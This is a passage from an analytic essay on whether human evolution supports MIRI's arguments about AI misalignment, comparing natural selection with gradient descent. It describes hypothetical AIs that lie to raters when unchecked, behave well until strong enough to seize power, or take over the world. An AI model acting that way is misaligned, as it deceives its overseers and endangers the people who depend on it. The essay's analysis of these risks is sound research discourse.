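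The study covers one region of a country with an unusually generous welfare state. It also counts only a person's own descendants, leaving out the help to relatives that inclusive fitness includes. But studies of other rich countries, with shorter follow-up, had found similar results for parents and children. I take this as good evidence that people in such countries have far fewer children than would serve their genes best.

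Goodman and colleagues think the result fits the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's hypothesis that humans evolved to strive for wealth and status and to weigh these against having children, because until recently wealth and status closely predicted how many of a person's children would survive and reproduce. Now nearly every child survives, few people are too poor to have children, and modern labour markets give parents far more scope to compete. So people go on investing in a few children, even though this lowers their fitness. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares say about sugar, but it differs in a way that matters for the proxy claim, because wealth and status are not odd things to want, and someone who understood early human societies might well have predicted the desire for them.

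### When did human alignment break?

In 2023 the writer Kaj Sotala disputed Yudkowsky's account, in which humans diverged from genetic fitness late and quickly. Sotala denied that fitness had been the target and that contraception had caused a divergence.

For the first point, he imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder has 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of the light variant of a colour gene and 80 copies of the dark variant. All the lightest moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark variant from 80 to 2,600. Dividing each new count by the old one gives a fitness of 45 for the light variant and 32.5 for the dark one.

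If a breeder selects for pale moths, it would be strange to say that the breeder is selecting for fitness. The fitness numbers measure how strongly the breeder selects, and whatever colour the breeder preferred would have the higher fitness. Sotala argues that the arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) gives this view some academic support. It examines four major definitions of fitness and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

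Sotala adds that natural selection keeps changing what it favours. Light peppered moths were the norm in England until soot blackened some industrial cities, where dark ones then did better. When the air cleared, the light ones came back. Someone training an AI to classify pictures does not change the criterion like this. He thinks the better comparison is with particular wants that selection favoured, such as caring about one's children. People still care about their children after thousands of years of technology, so if the human case bears on AI at all, it is weak evidence that goals are *robust*.

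A commenter on Sotala's essay replied that breeders and natural selection favour a moth's colour for different reasons. A breeder who likes pale moths will go on choosing them when the city turns black. In the wild, the favoured colour changed when the soot came because birds could see the pale moths. Before and after the soot, the moths that survived and reproduced left more descendants, so it is reasonable to call reproduction the target and colour a means to it. I think this reply is right about moths and applies equally to human tastes. Sotala is still right that each generation of humans faced selection for particular traits, and that wanting to spread one's genes was never one of them.

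Sotala's second point is that people in traditional societies also limited their families. Citing an anthropology of childhood, he notes that Tapirapé families in Brazil were allowed only three children, and that 54 of the 141 births in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Such groups had to carry their children from camp to camp, and they had smaller families than neighbouring farmers, whose children could work. Sex alone was never enough to produce an adult descendant, because people also had to want to keep a baby alive. Sotala therefore thinks evolution gave us many desires and a complicated way of weighing them, which leads to more children in some conditions and fewer in others. He thinks modern people weigh their desires in the same way, and that this process has not broken down.

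Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) adds that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew herbal methods of birth control.

The evidence on recent fertility also counts against treating contraception as the turning point. Fertility in the Uppsala cohort was already below replacement, and its members had most of their children before the contraceptive pill came into use in the 1960s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that none of the usual explanations can account for why fertility has now fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They conjecture that modernity itself makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Biologists also have several competing explanations. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists the hypothesis that modern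 contraception separated sex from reproduction as only one of them, alongside Kaplan's idea about investment in children.

But the same motives can have different results in different conditions. A mother who could carry only one small child on the march may have raised more surviving children by not keeping another. The Finnish records also show a disadvantage to large families, while the Swedish ones show none that reduced the number of descendants. So the same tendency to limit births could once have increased people's genetic fitness and now reduces it. This is the divergence claim, which never required a change in what people want.

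When the commenter put this to him, Sotala agreed that a behaviour can persist while its effects change, and that an AI's behaviour might therefore stop serving its makers in a new setting. He objected to the stronger conclusion that human history shows abrupt, catastrophic divergence to be the default. The historical evidence helps him on that narrower question. Average fertility has fallen from almost 5 births per woman in 1950 to a little over 2. That is very fast for natural selection, but it took more than two human generations and left fertility near the replacement rate.

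When humans diverged from genetic fitness depends on what "aligned" means. If it means wanting fitness itself, our ancestors were never aligned and had no alignment to lose. If it means having wants that lead to many descendants, the link between our wants and our number of descendants has gradually weakened but still exists.

### Eight billion people

Cannell argues that MIRI has the example backwards. He compares the evolution of human intelligence with the development of powerful AI, judging each by its own measure of success. The feared result for AI is human extinction, which scores zero. For natural selection, he takes the measure to be something like the number of copies of human genes, by which humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. He adds that if alignment usually failed when a species became intelligent, the fossil record should contain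 the ruins of intelligent species that lost interest in reproducing, and we have found none.

He accepts that individual people often ignore their fitness but considers this irrelevant. He thinks Soares criticises a detail of evolution's design, that people don't calculate fitness in their heads, and overlooks that the design worked.

A commenter on Cannell's essay objected that he had picked the wrong measure. Selection favours genes that increase their *share* of a population, whatever happens to the total. Suppose each animal in a species leaves one surviving offspring on average. A new gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than the others, but it also harms every animal a little, and once all of them carry it, this harm cuts everyone's offspring by 20%. Carriers do better than the rest in each generation, so the gene spreads until every animal has it. Each animal then leaves 1.1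 × 0.8 = 0.88 offspring, so the population shrinks by 12% a generation and the species may die out.

Cannell replied that populations also compete with each other, so when such a gene ruins one, others take its place. The commenter agreed that this happens, but thought nearly all selection pressure comes from competition within a population. Cannell also said his argument didn't depend on the exact formula, because humans wouldn't count as a failure under any reasonable one.

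He has a point, but MIRI's mismatch claim is about what people want, and a large population doesn't show that anyone wanted one. People wanted food, safety and children who lived. Farming and medicine provided those things, and the population grew into the billions as a result. The missing ruins are not much evidence either, since we know of only one species that ever reached advanced technology. Humans have also had cheap, reliable birth control for only a few generations. At one child per couple, eight billion people would fall to about eight million in ten generations.

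That is unlikely to go on unchecked, because groups that have more children would make up a growing share of the population. Another commenter called natural selection "error correcting" in this sense. But the correction would take many generations and depends on selection continuing. It would offer little protection against an AI system that gained decisive power before anyone could correct it.

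In a later dialogue Cannell was less optimistic about a case like that. He said his comparison between species would no longer hold if the first AI past some threshold suddenly took over the world, which would be like one medieval person gaining power over everything by magic. He put the chance that the resulting world would score well on genetic fitness at between 50% and 90%, and agreed that this left a high risk of doom. He expects power to be spread over many AIs instead, whose departures from human interests would partly cancel out. Much of his disagreement with MIRI is therefore over how many powerful AIs there will be, and human evolution provides little evidence about that.

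The AI researcher Katja Grace goes further than Cannell. She argues that natural selection, in its broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas, tools and even rocks at the bottom of mountains. In her view, people may not spread their genes spectacularly, but they have a decent chance of lasting for a very long time and perhaps of settling other galaxies, which hardly anything else could do. She finds it surprising that crude urges that worked in 200,000 BC still work so well, though she also thinks there is a large chance that humanity will wreck itself.

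Readers objected that this makes success too easy, since any sufficiently persistent thing would count as aligned. A more damaging objection, it seems to me, is that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so a capable species will tend to pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. An AI with strange goals would probably be good at surviving too, but that would not make it good for the people who built it, because human welfare is not useful for most goals in the way that survival is. So even if Grace is right about humanity, this would reassure AI developers only if all they wanted was for their AI to survive.

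### Would you agree to be replaced?

Soares tests more directly whether people want genetic fitness by imagining that someone offers it to them. In one of his thought experiments, someone proposes to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a device that does the job the enjoyment evolved to do, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food, but by calculation and with more foresight. In case losing that enjoyment would make you less appealing to potential partners, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to make up for it. Someone who wanted only genetic fitness would accept the offer.

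Soares's sharper test is to imagine that you could die now and have your atoms turned into something that works as hard as possible to spread your genes. A real fitness-maximiser could hardly get a better offer, but most people would find it abhorrent. Soares says he would gladly accept if the replacement instead pursued what he himself would want on full reflection, so his refusal isn't only fear of death.

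The tests show fairly convincingly that people don't hold genetic fitness as an overriding goal. They are much weaker evidence of how far people stray from it in practice, because nobody has ever had such an offer. Soares mentions a reasonable counterargument, that no small change to human psychology would greatly raise a person's fitness, or natural selection would already have made it. I expect this was true of our ancestors. But in Uppsala, a slightly stronger wish for another child would have greatly raised a person's fitness, and selection has had little time to respond.

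*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises a different objection, that selection concerns genes as units of heredity rather than as stretches of DNA. An animal that made spare copies of its DNA in every cell would not be any fitter, because fitness is about producing offspring with the same traits. Many people do want descendants, or at least a future full of people like themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people care about family and perhaps about passing on some traits, but not about genes specifically. The essay answers that spreading genes amounts to passing on traits.

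I think this weakens Soares's example of children who move their minds to silicon, because such children might still inherit their parents' traits. It weakens the replacement example less, because people would surely refuse that offer even if the machine promised to fill the world with people who resembled them. It also doesn't explain why people have so few children when each one carries their traits. One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* summed up the position well by saying that humans produce far more babies than they would by chance and far fewer than the optimum, and that whether this counts as aligned is a matter of interpretation.

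One objection is that natural selection never wanted anything, so there is no fact about whether it would have preferred descendants, copies of a genome or something else, and humans cannot have failed it. Soares accepts this but thinks it makes matters worse, because an AI might see its makers the same way. It could notice that on some interpretations humans wouldn't like what it was doing, judge that humans are too incoherent to have clear goals, and carry on regardless.

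Soares's reply is fair as a warning about indifference, since the vagueness of someone's wishes gives nobody a reason to serve them. But it also weakens his argument, because the mismatch claim needs a definite target that the resulting minds missed. The vaguer the target, the less we can learn about training from the miss. The best defence is that some variants spread at the expense of others because of their effects on reproduction, which gives us a standard for measuring the mismatch whether or not anything wanted that result.

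### Failing to maximise and dying out

Which of the five claims the human case supports depends on what one takes fitness to be.

| Meaning of fitness | How humans have done | Effect on MIRI's claims |
|---|---|---|
| A person's share of the gene pool | Far below what they could achieve in rich countries | Mismatch and divergence claims hold; proxy claim holds in part |
| Having the traits that selection favoured, such as love of one's children | People still have them | Mismatch and divergence claims lose their example |
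| The number of humans | Enormously successful, with growth now slowing | Mismatch claim holds; divergence claim fails so far |
| The survival of humanity | Successful so far | Mismatch claim holds for most people; divergence claim fails so far |

I think the first row is the right one for MIRI's question, because selection changes shares of the gene pool. The proxy claim is only partly true there, since a taste for frozen ice cream is odd but a wish for status or healthy children is not.

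No row gives much support to the jump claim. Fertility fell over generations, with no sign of a sudden failure of human goals. The evidence about children does not bear on the human leap in ability.

The choice of standard matters most for the loss claim. MIRI's critics ask whether humans have wiped out what selection favoured, while Soares asks whether they pursue it. People can fail his test for centuries without dying out. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for AI, counting any survivors as success, and the human example so far meets it. People have had reliable contraception for decades and know quite well what selection favoured, yet they still have about two children each.

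So far, humans have neglected their training target without destroying it. Soares would say this is only because people's options are still narrow, and that with much more power they would abandon their genes, as in his case of the silicon children. He may well be right, but that is a prediction. The step from the human record to a future with almost nothing of value comes from his argument about extremes.

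## How natural selection and gradient descent differ

MIRI draws conclusions about what gradient descent will produce from a fact about what natural selection produced. This inference works only if the two processes are alike in whatever respect caused that fact. Both start with something that performs badly and improve its score in small steps, and neither needs anyone to understand the result. But they differ in what they change, how often they change it and how much information goes into each change. Both sides of the dispute think these differences help their case.

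### One round of each process

Ancestral human parents passed on copies of their genomes, with a few copying errors and with the mother's and father's variants shuffled together. Each child grew a body and a brain from the result, learned for some years, left some number of surviving children and perhaps helped relatives leave more. Selection depended only on this total, which combined the effects of everything the person did, from clever hunting to an unlucky marriage, with no record of which genes had helped. Variants became more common if their bearers did better on average.

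Gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly after each batch of text, and the next batch follows within seconds.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of gene variants in a population | Every weight of one network |
| What earns the score | A whole life | Each predicted word, or each attempt at a task |
| Length of a round | About 25 years in humans | Seconds |
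| What the round reveals | Which variants left more copies | A slope for every weight |
| Who sets the score | Nobody | The developers |

Reinforcement learning narrows the gap in the second row. An AI agent may work on a program for hours and get a single score at the end, based on whether the program runs. This is a little like measuring an organism's whole life by its number of children. But gradient descent still uses that score to calculate a change to every weight, and developers can run the same task thousands of times in an afternoon.

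The basic formulas look alike:

Δ*w* = −*η* ∇*L*(*w*)

Δ*z̄* = *G* *β*, where *β* = ∇ ln *W̄*(*z̄*)

The first is the weight update in compact form. *w* is the list of all the network's weights, and Δ*w* is the change in them. *L*(*w*) is the loss of a network with those weights, and the gradient, ∇*L*(*w*), lists the loss's slope for each weight. The learning rate *η* is the step size.

The biologist Russell Lande published the second equation in 1979. *z̄* is a list of the population's average values for some traits, such as height and fondness for sweet food, and Δ*z̄* is the change in those averages over one generation. *W̄* is the population's average fitness. The selection gradient *β* measures how steeply the logarithm of average fitness rises with the average of each trait while the others stay fixed. The logarithm appears because selection changes shares of the gene pool, and so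 responds to proportional differences in fitness. *G* is the genetic covariance matrix, a table whose diagonal entries give the heritable variation in each trait and whose other entries give how strongly each pair of traits is inherited together. The equation assumes that traits vary roughly along a bell curve and that a trait's effect on fitness does not depend on how common the trait is.

An invented example shows what *G* does. Suppose selection favours a sweet tooth, with a gradient of 0.1, and is indifferent to a liking for soft textures. The heritable variation is 0.4 in the first trait and 0.5 in the second, and their covariance is 0.2. In one generation the averages change by

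sweet tooth: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04

soft textures: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.02

The liking for soft textures grows although it does nothing for fitness, because some of the genes behind it also influence a trait that does. This is a small example of the proxy claim. The plain weight update has no such term, because it has only the single number *η* where Lande's equation has *G*. But networks get similar side effects because each weight takes part in many behaviours, so a step that improves one answer will alter others. The comparison with evolution holds up quite well on this point.

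The analogy is weaker on what changes. *z̄* describes a population, and no single organism climbs Lande's slope, because each one has the same genome for life. Gradient descent keeps changing one network while that network is already working.

### When mutation and selection amount to a gradient step

Under strong assumptions, the resemblance between the two formulas becomes a mathematical result. The result concerns a procedure that changes a network's weights by small random amounts instead of using calculus. If the changed network has a lower loss, the procedure keeps it. If the loss is higher by an amount *d*, the procedure keeps the changed network only with probability e^(−*sd*), where *s* is how strict the selection is. Otherwise it goes back to the old network. It then repeats these steps.

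Suppose there is one weight, the slope of the loss is 2, each mutation moves the weight up or down by 0.01, and *s* is 10. A downward mutation lowers the loss by 0.02 and always survives. An upward one raises the loss by 0.02 and survives with probability e^(−0.2), about 0.82. The average move is

½ × (−0.01) + ½ × 0.82 × 0.01 = −0.0009

For very small mutations of typical size *σ*, the average move is −(*sσ*²/2) × slope, which is the weight update with a learning rate of *sσ*²/2. In the example, this formula gives −0.001, and the difference between the two figures shrinks as the mutations get smaller. So mutation and selection take a gradient step on average, with random noise added.

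The derivation needs a score that never changes and a genome of fixed length made of continuous numbers. Mutations must be tiny and equally likely in every direction. The simplest version also assumes one lineage at a time and no sexual reproduction, although a larger sexual population also works if genes mix freely through all of it, so that it never splits into species. None of these conditions holds exactly in nature. DNA has four letters with no values in between, and the score changes because, for example, a gene for having sons is an advantage when males are scarce but not when they are common.

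Critics argue that the equivalence means little even where its assumptions hold. In real training, the noise comes from the choice of examples, so a batch with a lot of French moves all the weights that deal with French together, whereas random mutations have no such pattern. Natural selection also works through animals leaving more or fewer descendants, while in the simplified model each candidate is compared with its parent and the worse one is discarded. The strongest objection is that almost any search by small local trials will follow the slope on average, because nothing else in the set-up distinguishes one direction from another. The result therefore tells us little about natural selection in particular. Defenders reply that simple models often capture the important features of a process, and that they need this one mainly to support the modest mismatch claim.

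The averages also leave out a huge difference in computation. Each random trial tests only one direction. Finding the slope for each of a billion weights this way would take about a billion trials, while calculus gives them all in a single backward pass, which takes a few times as much computation as running the network once.

The equivalence also doesn't establish *which* solutions each process finds first, and Yudkowsky's claim that a mismatch is likely depends on that. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who objects to MIRI's use of evolution, points out that a mutation that leads to a brain doing very long chains of computation can spread if the brain doesn't use too much energy. Training a network favours short computations, because the number of layers limits their length. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using the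 example of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights that Meta released in 2024. It has 126 layers with about four successive operations in each, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row to produce each token (a word or a piece of one). Their "wild guess" is that such a model consists largely of memorised, fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structures.

That description resembles Hubinger and colleagues' network of habits more than their searcher. If it were complete, it would weaken the divergence claim, because a bundle of habits has no goal that new options could offer better ways to reach. But Yudkowsky and Soares add that models seemed less shallow in 2025 than the year before, and that models which reason in writing can get around the limit. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers can take about five million steps in a row, so this difference has been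 getting smaller.

1a3orn also asks what else the evolution analogy has predicted about neural networks. Defenders of the analogy cite several parallels. Species that adapt closely to one niche do badly outside it, and networks that fit their training data too closely do badly on new data. Both lose abilities that they stop using. Bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic tend to lose out to ordinary bacteria when the drug is absent, and networks hardened against deliberately misleading inputs often perform worse on normal ones. 1a3orn answers that people found these parallels after the fact, whereas brain research has inspired network designs. The parallels are real, but they concern performance rather than what a system wants, so they don't support the five claims.

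### 750 megabytes

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes, as much as 1,080 genomes. Compressed to 4 bits each, which reduces performance only slightly, they would still match about 270 genomes. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits would match about 2,700. The real difference is larger, because much of our DNA is repetitive and has no known function.

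File sizes don't measure learning, so the rate matters more. Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection could add only a handful of bits to the human line per generation. If half of all children die before they can have children of their own, selection makes one yes-or-no choice per life, which is one bit. If only one child in eight survives, that is three bits. Sexual reproduction can raise the limit because it lets selection act on many genes at once. In an idealised model, the physicist David MacKay put the limit for a genome of our size in the thousands of bits. In the earlier example of gradient descent, the model put a probability of 0.1 on "Paris", so the right answer gave it about 3.3 bits of information. A batch of a thousand such words offers up to 3,300 bits. Real batches are far bigger, and the next one arrives in seconds instead of decades.

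The human "takeoff" in *AGI Ruin* took about 50,000 years, or 2,000 generations. At three bits per generation, that is 6,000 bits, about as much information as a paragraph of text. Even on MacKay's more generous limit, changes to the genome seem unlikely to account for most of the progress from stone tools to the Moon. That progress came largely from people learning during their lives and passing on what they learned, which happened far faster than selection could change them. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a critic's essay, describes MIRI's argument as the expectation that gradient descent will likewise build an inner process that gains abilities faster than gradient descent itself can add them. Human learning could far outpace natural selection because selection was extremely slow. Gradient descent is fast and writes skills directly into the network, so the gap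 in speed between the inner and outer processes is narrower and the jump claim is weaker. An AI that keeps learning by itself after training could widen the gap again.

The genome's small capacity may also explain why we evolved tastes such as a liking for sugar. A few genes can encode that liking, but not an understanding of what helps people reproduce. If this limit is why people love sweetness, gradient descent is less likely to produce such crude proxies, because it can store a thousand times as much information. That weakens the proxy claim, at least in situations that training covers.

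### A recipe for a learner

The adult human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. The genome's 6 billion bits amount to 0.00006 of a bit per connection, too few to specify each one. The genome must instead encode how to build a brain that learns most of the details from experience. 1a3orn therefore objects to MIRI that evolution "grows hyperparameters for minds", hyperparameters being the settings that developers fix before training begins, such as the number of layers. A child doesn't inherit a love of ice cream, for example, but tastes some, finds it rewarding, and learns to want more. 1a3orn thinks that an account of human desires that starts from this learning process makes misalignment look much less likely.

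In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the analogy into three parts. First, people run an automatic "outer" process that searches for an "inner" one. Second, the outer process does the design work, so people don't know how the result functions. Third, the finished inner process is the intelligence and no longer needs the outer one, just as a person can answer a hard question without waiting for several generations of descendants. Byrnes expects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as ours, could have any two of these features but not all three.

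In Byrnes's alternative analogy, the genome corresponds to the program that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and the thinking adult to the trained system. Engineers take the place of evolution. The difference he identifies matters whether or not a human childhood is a better guide to AI training than evolution is.

Byrnes's case that people will design AI's learning algorithms themselves, rather than find them by automatic search, is partly historical. People who built flying machines studied birds and air and then tried things out, rather than breeding machines over many generations, and every well-known learning algorithm had a human inventor. He also argues that automatic search suits programs that take little computation to run but have too many rules for anyone to write down, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take so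 much computation to run that trying out millions of them is impractical, and they rest on a few simple ideas that people can find for themselves.

How far this separates AI from evolution depends on how much of the design work people do. People invented gradient descent and the layout of today's networks, but the third feature on Byrnes's list fits recent language models fairly well, since gradient descent sets their weights and the weights then mostly stay fixed while the model is in use. The second fits them partly, because nobody programmed the skills and preferences inside those weights and researchers can read them only in fragments. Byrnes said in 2021 that GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, was probably not the type of learning system that would suffice for AGI by itself. Developers have since taken systems of that type much further, so current practice is closer to the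 picture he thought unlikely than he expected. It still differs from evolution, because gradient descent shapes the mind itself rather than a recipe for building one.

The forum user CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, asked about this mismatch of levels. Natural selection shaped the brain's layout, starting state and learning rules, whereas AI developers choose all of those, and gradient descent is the learning rule. Byrnes answered that this was basically correct, and attributed some of the disagreement to differing views in psychology. He places Steven Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides in a school that thinks learning within a lifetime matters less than inherited mechanisms, and guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school. People who think the genome specifies much of what we want will find evolution a closer match to AI training than people who think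 it specifies a learner with a few drives.

Byrnes still accepts the weak version of the mismatch claim, and in the same answer he calls evolution a perfectly fine example of it. In another exchange that year, he used a thought experiment to show that more of the analogy holds even when a competent engineer replaces evolution. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans on the savannah 100,000 years ago to spread their genes. She gives them a good learning algorithm and drives that are sensible at the time, so that injuries hurt and sugar tastes nice. She then tests the design and lets it run. Today she would find her humans avoiding ladders out of superstition, taking drugs to reduce the appetite she gave them, and satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games indoors.

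The divergence claim does not depend on the narrow genome or on evolution's lack of foresight, because it rests on the fact that human wants served reproduction on the savannah and stopped serving it when technology changed what people could do. The proxy claim survives in part. Natural selection has no foresight and so could not have anticipated horoscopes, but a designer who had given humans a liking for sugar might well have anticipated sweets. The differences do weaken the inference from the human record to how often mismatches occur. Evolution produced minds that learn but never trained one directly, so it is not an example of a process that adjusts a mind's connections towards a target and misses. The weak version of the mismatch claim needs no such example, but Yudkowsky's stronger version, that the same thing will probably happen to AI, relied on humans as the only known case.

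### What developers control

The table's last row gives the difference that critics raise most often. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* reconstructs MIRI's reasoning as saying that evolution is like a loss function and humans don't want to minimise that loss, so AIs won't want to minimise theirs. But developers want an AI that is honest and useful, not one that wants a low loss. Evolution has no purpose apart from its score, whereas developers use the loss as a tool and can change it when they see that it isn't producing the AI they want.

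The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He calls the risk that misaligned systems take over "enormously important". He thinks evolution is a fine analogy for giving a layperson the gist of training, or for showing that systems in unfamiliar conditions don't automatically do what training rewarded. But he thinks it is a bad guide to how difficult alignment is, mainly because evolution wasn't trying to make creatures that would go on maximising genetic fitness in new environments, while developers will be trying to do the equivalent.

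MacAskill then lists what developers can do that evolution could not. They can watch an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behaviour. They can shape a single mind in detail throughout training instead of choosing among random genomes. Interpretability tools give them a partial view of what happens inside a network. They can also train against any general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection very strongly rewarded.

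These abilities weaken the proxy claim most. The aliens in MIRI's parable have to guess what the apes' descendants will want, whereas developers can observe how an AI behaves. They would discover that the agent had learned to seek red things instead of doors the first time they put it in a maze with a blue door. Testing helps less with the divergence claim, because developers can't stage some situations. If you told a man he was emperor of the galaxy to see what he would do, he wouldn't believe you. Similarly, a test of whether an AI would seize real power is informative only if the AI believes the opportunity is real, and giving it a real one would be reckless. Giving the AI a little more power at a time also has a flaw, because a disloyal AI may behave well until it has enough power to succeed.

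Testing does little to weaken the jump claim if abilities spread faster than developers can test. It also doesn't address the loss claim, which is about what follows if an AI's goals end up as far from human good as our goals are from fitness. Training an AI not to want power for its own sake may not answer the loss claim either, because the AI could still seek power as a means to another goal, and that goal could be bad for people.

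MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied to MacAskill that engineers do have tools evolution lacked, but that these are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He uses evolution to show that the link between the training target and what a much smarter mind finally pursues is complicated and depends on accidents, not to argue that we will fail because evolution did. He expects patches to be easy to find and look convincing, then fail under pressure. Another defender of the book separates its argument into stages. The human case is meant to show that training has complicated effects on preferences, even in a single run. Further premises are that some complications are hard to spot and repair, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on itself or built new AIs. On this reading, MacAskill faults the evolution analogy for not supporting a conclusion that it was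 never meant to support alone.

That is a fair defence of the book, but accepting it means granting most of MacAskill's objection. Nobody looked for complications or tried to repair them while humans evolved, so human evolution cannot show that spotting or repairing them is hard. Those premises are needed to get from "alignment is not automatic" to "alignment will fail".

### A concept that arrived too late

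Natural selection could not favour people who wanted genetic fitness, because no one had the concept until biologists developed it, long after human desires had evolved.

Developers normally train a language model to predict enormous quantities of human writing before they reward it for being helpful. To predict what people write, the model has to become good at telling kindness from flattery, or a promise kept from a promise broken. By the time the rewards begin, the network already contains the concepts the developers care about, and a small adjustment might be enough to make those concepts guide its behaviour.

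Yudkowsky and Soares answer that knowing is different from caring. In the supplement to their book, they compare a language model to a person locked in a box who must learn from trillions of examples to predict a conversation between two utterly alien creatures. The prisoner might learn to predict perfectly what the creatures say about betraying a friend without acquiring any friends. They also write that a person doesn't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say.

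Biologists understand genetic fitness as well as anyone can and still don't organise their lives around it, but they are a poor precedent for language models. They show that a concept learned late does not displace wants that are already there, whereas a language model learns concepts before it acquires wants. The prisoner in the box is also a poor precedent, because he had aims of his own before he heard the first alien word, while a network starts from random weights and has no earlier aims.

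This difference does not ensure that training picks the right concept. A model that understands helpfulness also understands what looks helpful to the person giving the rating. Being helpful and looking helpful usually earn the same reward, but when they differ, looking helpful earns more. So an AI could well end up with a proxy, but one its developers could name in advance, more like our wish for status than our preference for frozen over melted ice cream. This considerably weakens the proxy claim.

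The same difference weakens one step of the jump claim. In item 22, Yudkowsky compared finding a simple core of alignment with finding a want for genetic fitness. Natural selection would have had to produce the concept of genetic fitness before it could produce a want for it. A language model already has the relevant concepts, so the comparison makes the task look harder than it is. The difference doesn't affect the divergence claim, because any remaining gap between an AI's goals and ours could still widen as the AI gains more options. The reasoning behind the loss claim also holds, but its starting point is less likely, because an AI whose goals grew out of human concepts may have goals closer to ours than ours are to genetic fitness.

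### Kindness as a by-product

MIRI agrees that the processes differ. The supplement to the book stresses the differences and argues that some of them make things worse. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans turned out fairly kind and fairly honest for reasons that do not apply to AI.

The first reason is that the genome is small. Our ancestors did better when others saw them as good friends and honest partners. The ideal strategy for spreading genes would have been to seem honest and lie whenever it was safe, but a complete guide to lying would not fit into a handful of genes. Our ancestors also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie would go undetected. Genes that made people really care about friends and honesty were a shorter solution, so selection favoured them. Gradient descent has room for a massive number of conversational patterns, so the short solution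 is much less necessary.

The other reason is that our ancestors could use their own brains to predict other people's, a shortcut that may explain why we wince at other people's injuries. A new network has no such brain to use. Natural selection may later have applied the same machinery to the self, which would explain why we think of ourselves as one person among others. Yudkowsky and Soares call kindness a "glorious accident" and doubt that it is common even among evolved creatures. They imagine aliens who were good at arithmetic before they lived in large groups, and who instinctively recognise that one individual shares 50 per cent of their genes and another 12.5 per cent. Such aliens might have had no use for general goodwill. They compare expecting kindness from an AI to expecting a robot arm to contain blood because human arms do.

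They also reject raising AIs in a simulated tribe as a remedy. They write that rerunning evolution from jellyfish would almost certainly not give us the same values, and that replacing natural selection with gradient descent is a much bigger change than rerunning evolution.

Much of this is conjecture, as they acknowledge. They call the story about modelling other minds a "decent guess" and expect biologists to have missed at least one vital factor. Their own examples suggest that the account is incomplete. Lions live in groups and have similar brains, yet the supplement mentions that they routinely kill each other's cubs. Similar brains are evidently not enough to produce kindness, and whatever else is needed may or may not have a counterpart in AI training.

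The genome argument is the stronger of the two. If raters can check an AI's honesty in 90 cases out of 100, an AI that is always honest and one that is honest only in those 90 will get the same marks on them. In the other ten, the second AI can score higher by telling raters what they want to hear. It needs to store more, because it must also know when it is safe to lie. A genome might not have room for this, but a network does. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that more capacity can make things worse. But a network with room for the exceptions also has room for a much more detailed version of what its makers want than any genome could hold. Yudkowsky and Soares also grant that gradient descent keeps some preference for simple solutions. The outcome depends on how strong that preference is and on how many cases the raters can't check, which is partly up to developers, and neither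 factor depends on human evolution.

The argument about brains doesn't account for what language models train on. A network starts out unlike a human, but a language model spends most of its early training learning to continue human writing, and developers then build the assistant from what the network learned. Our ancestors had a self first and used it to understand others, whereas the model learns to represent other people before it has anything like a self. Some sharing between its representations of itself and of others is at least as plausible as it was in apes, even if it runs in the opposite direction. Experiments on trained models, rather than stories about ancestral apes, can settle how much sharing there is.

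If the reply succeeds, it strengthens the loss claim, because it removes a reason to think AIs might turn out decent the way humans did. It also slightly strengthens the proxy claim, since a process that can store more patterns has more ways to score well. It doesn't affect the mismatch, divergence or jump claims.

This argument creates a problem for MIRI, however. If gradient descent differs so much from natural selection that human kindness is no evidence about AI, critics can say the same of human indifference to genetic fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the two inferences are not symmetrical. Kindness is a particular result that needed particular causes, while most possible outcomes miss the target, so a change of process makes kindness less likely but doesn't make missing the target any less likely. This may be right, but it depends on the claim that few possible goals are good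 for people, which they would have to defend in the same way if humans had never evolved.

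## Whether evolution is the only relevant case

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called human evolution "the only case we know about" and used that claim to argue that what can go wrong in AI training probably will. If other cases resemble AI training as closely as evolution does, they deserve weight too, and they may not all support the same conclusion.

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by the blogger Zack Davis, states the premise more exactly. Its characters are Doomimir, whose views are close to MIRI's, and Simplicia, who thinks deep learning works much better than Doomimir allows. When Simplicia asks for evidence that present methods of aligning AI will fail, Doomimir brings up human evolution. She is disappointed, because she has been hearing that analogy for fifteen years and was hoping for something about neural networks. Doomimir answers that evolution is "our only example of an outer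 optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence". He knows that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but he doesn't think the differences affect the lesson.

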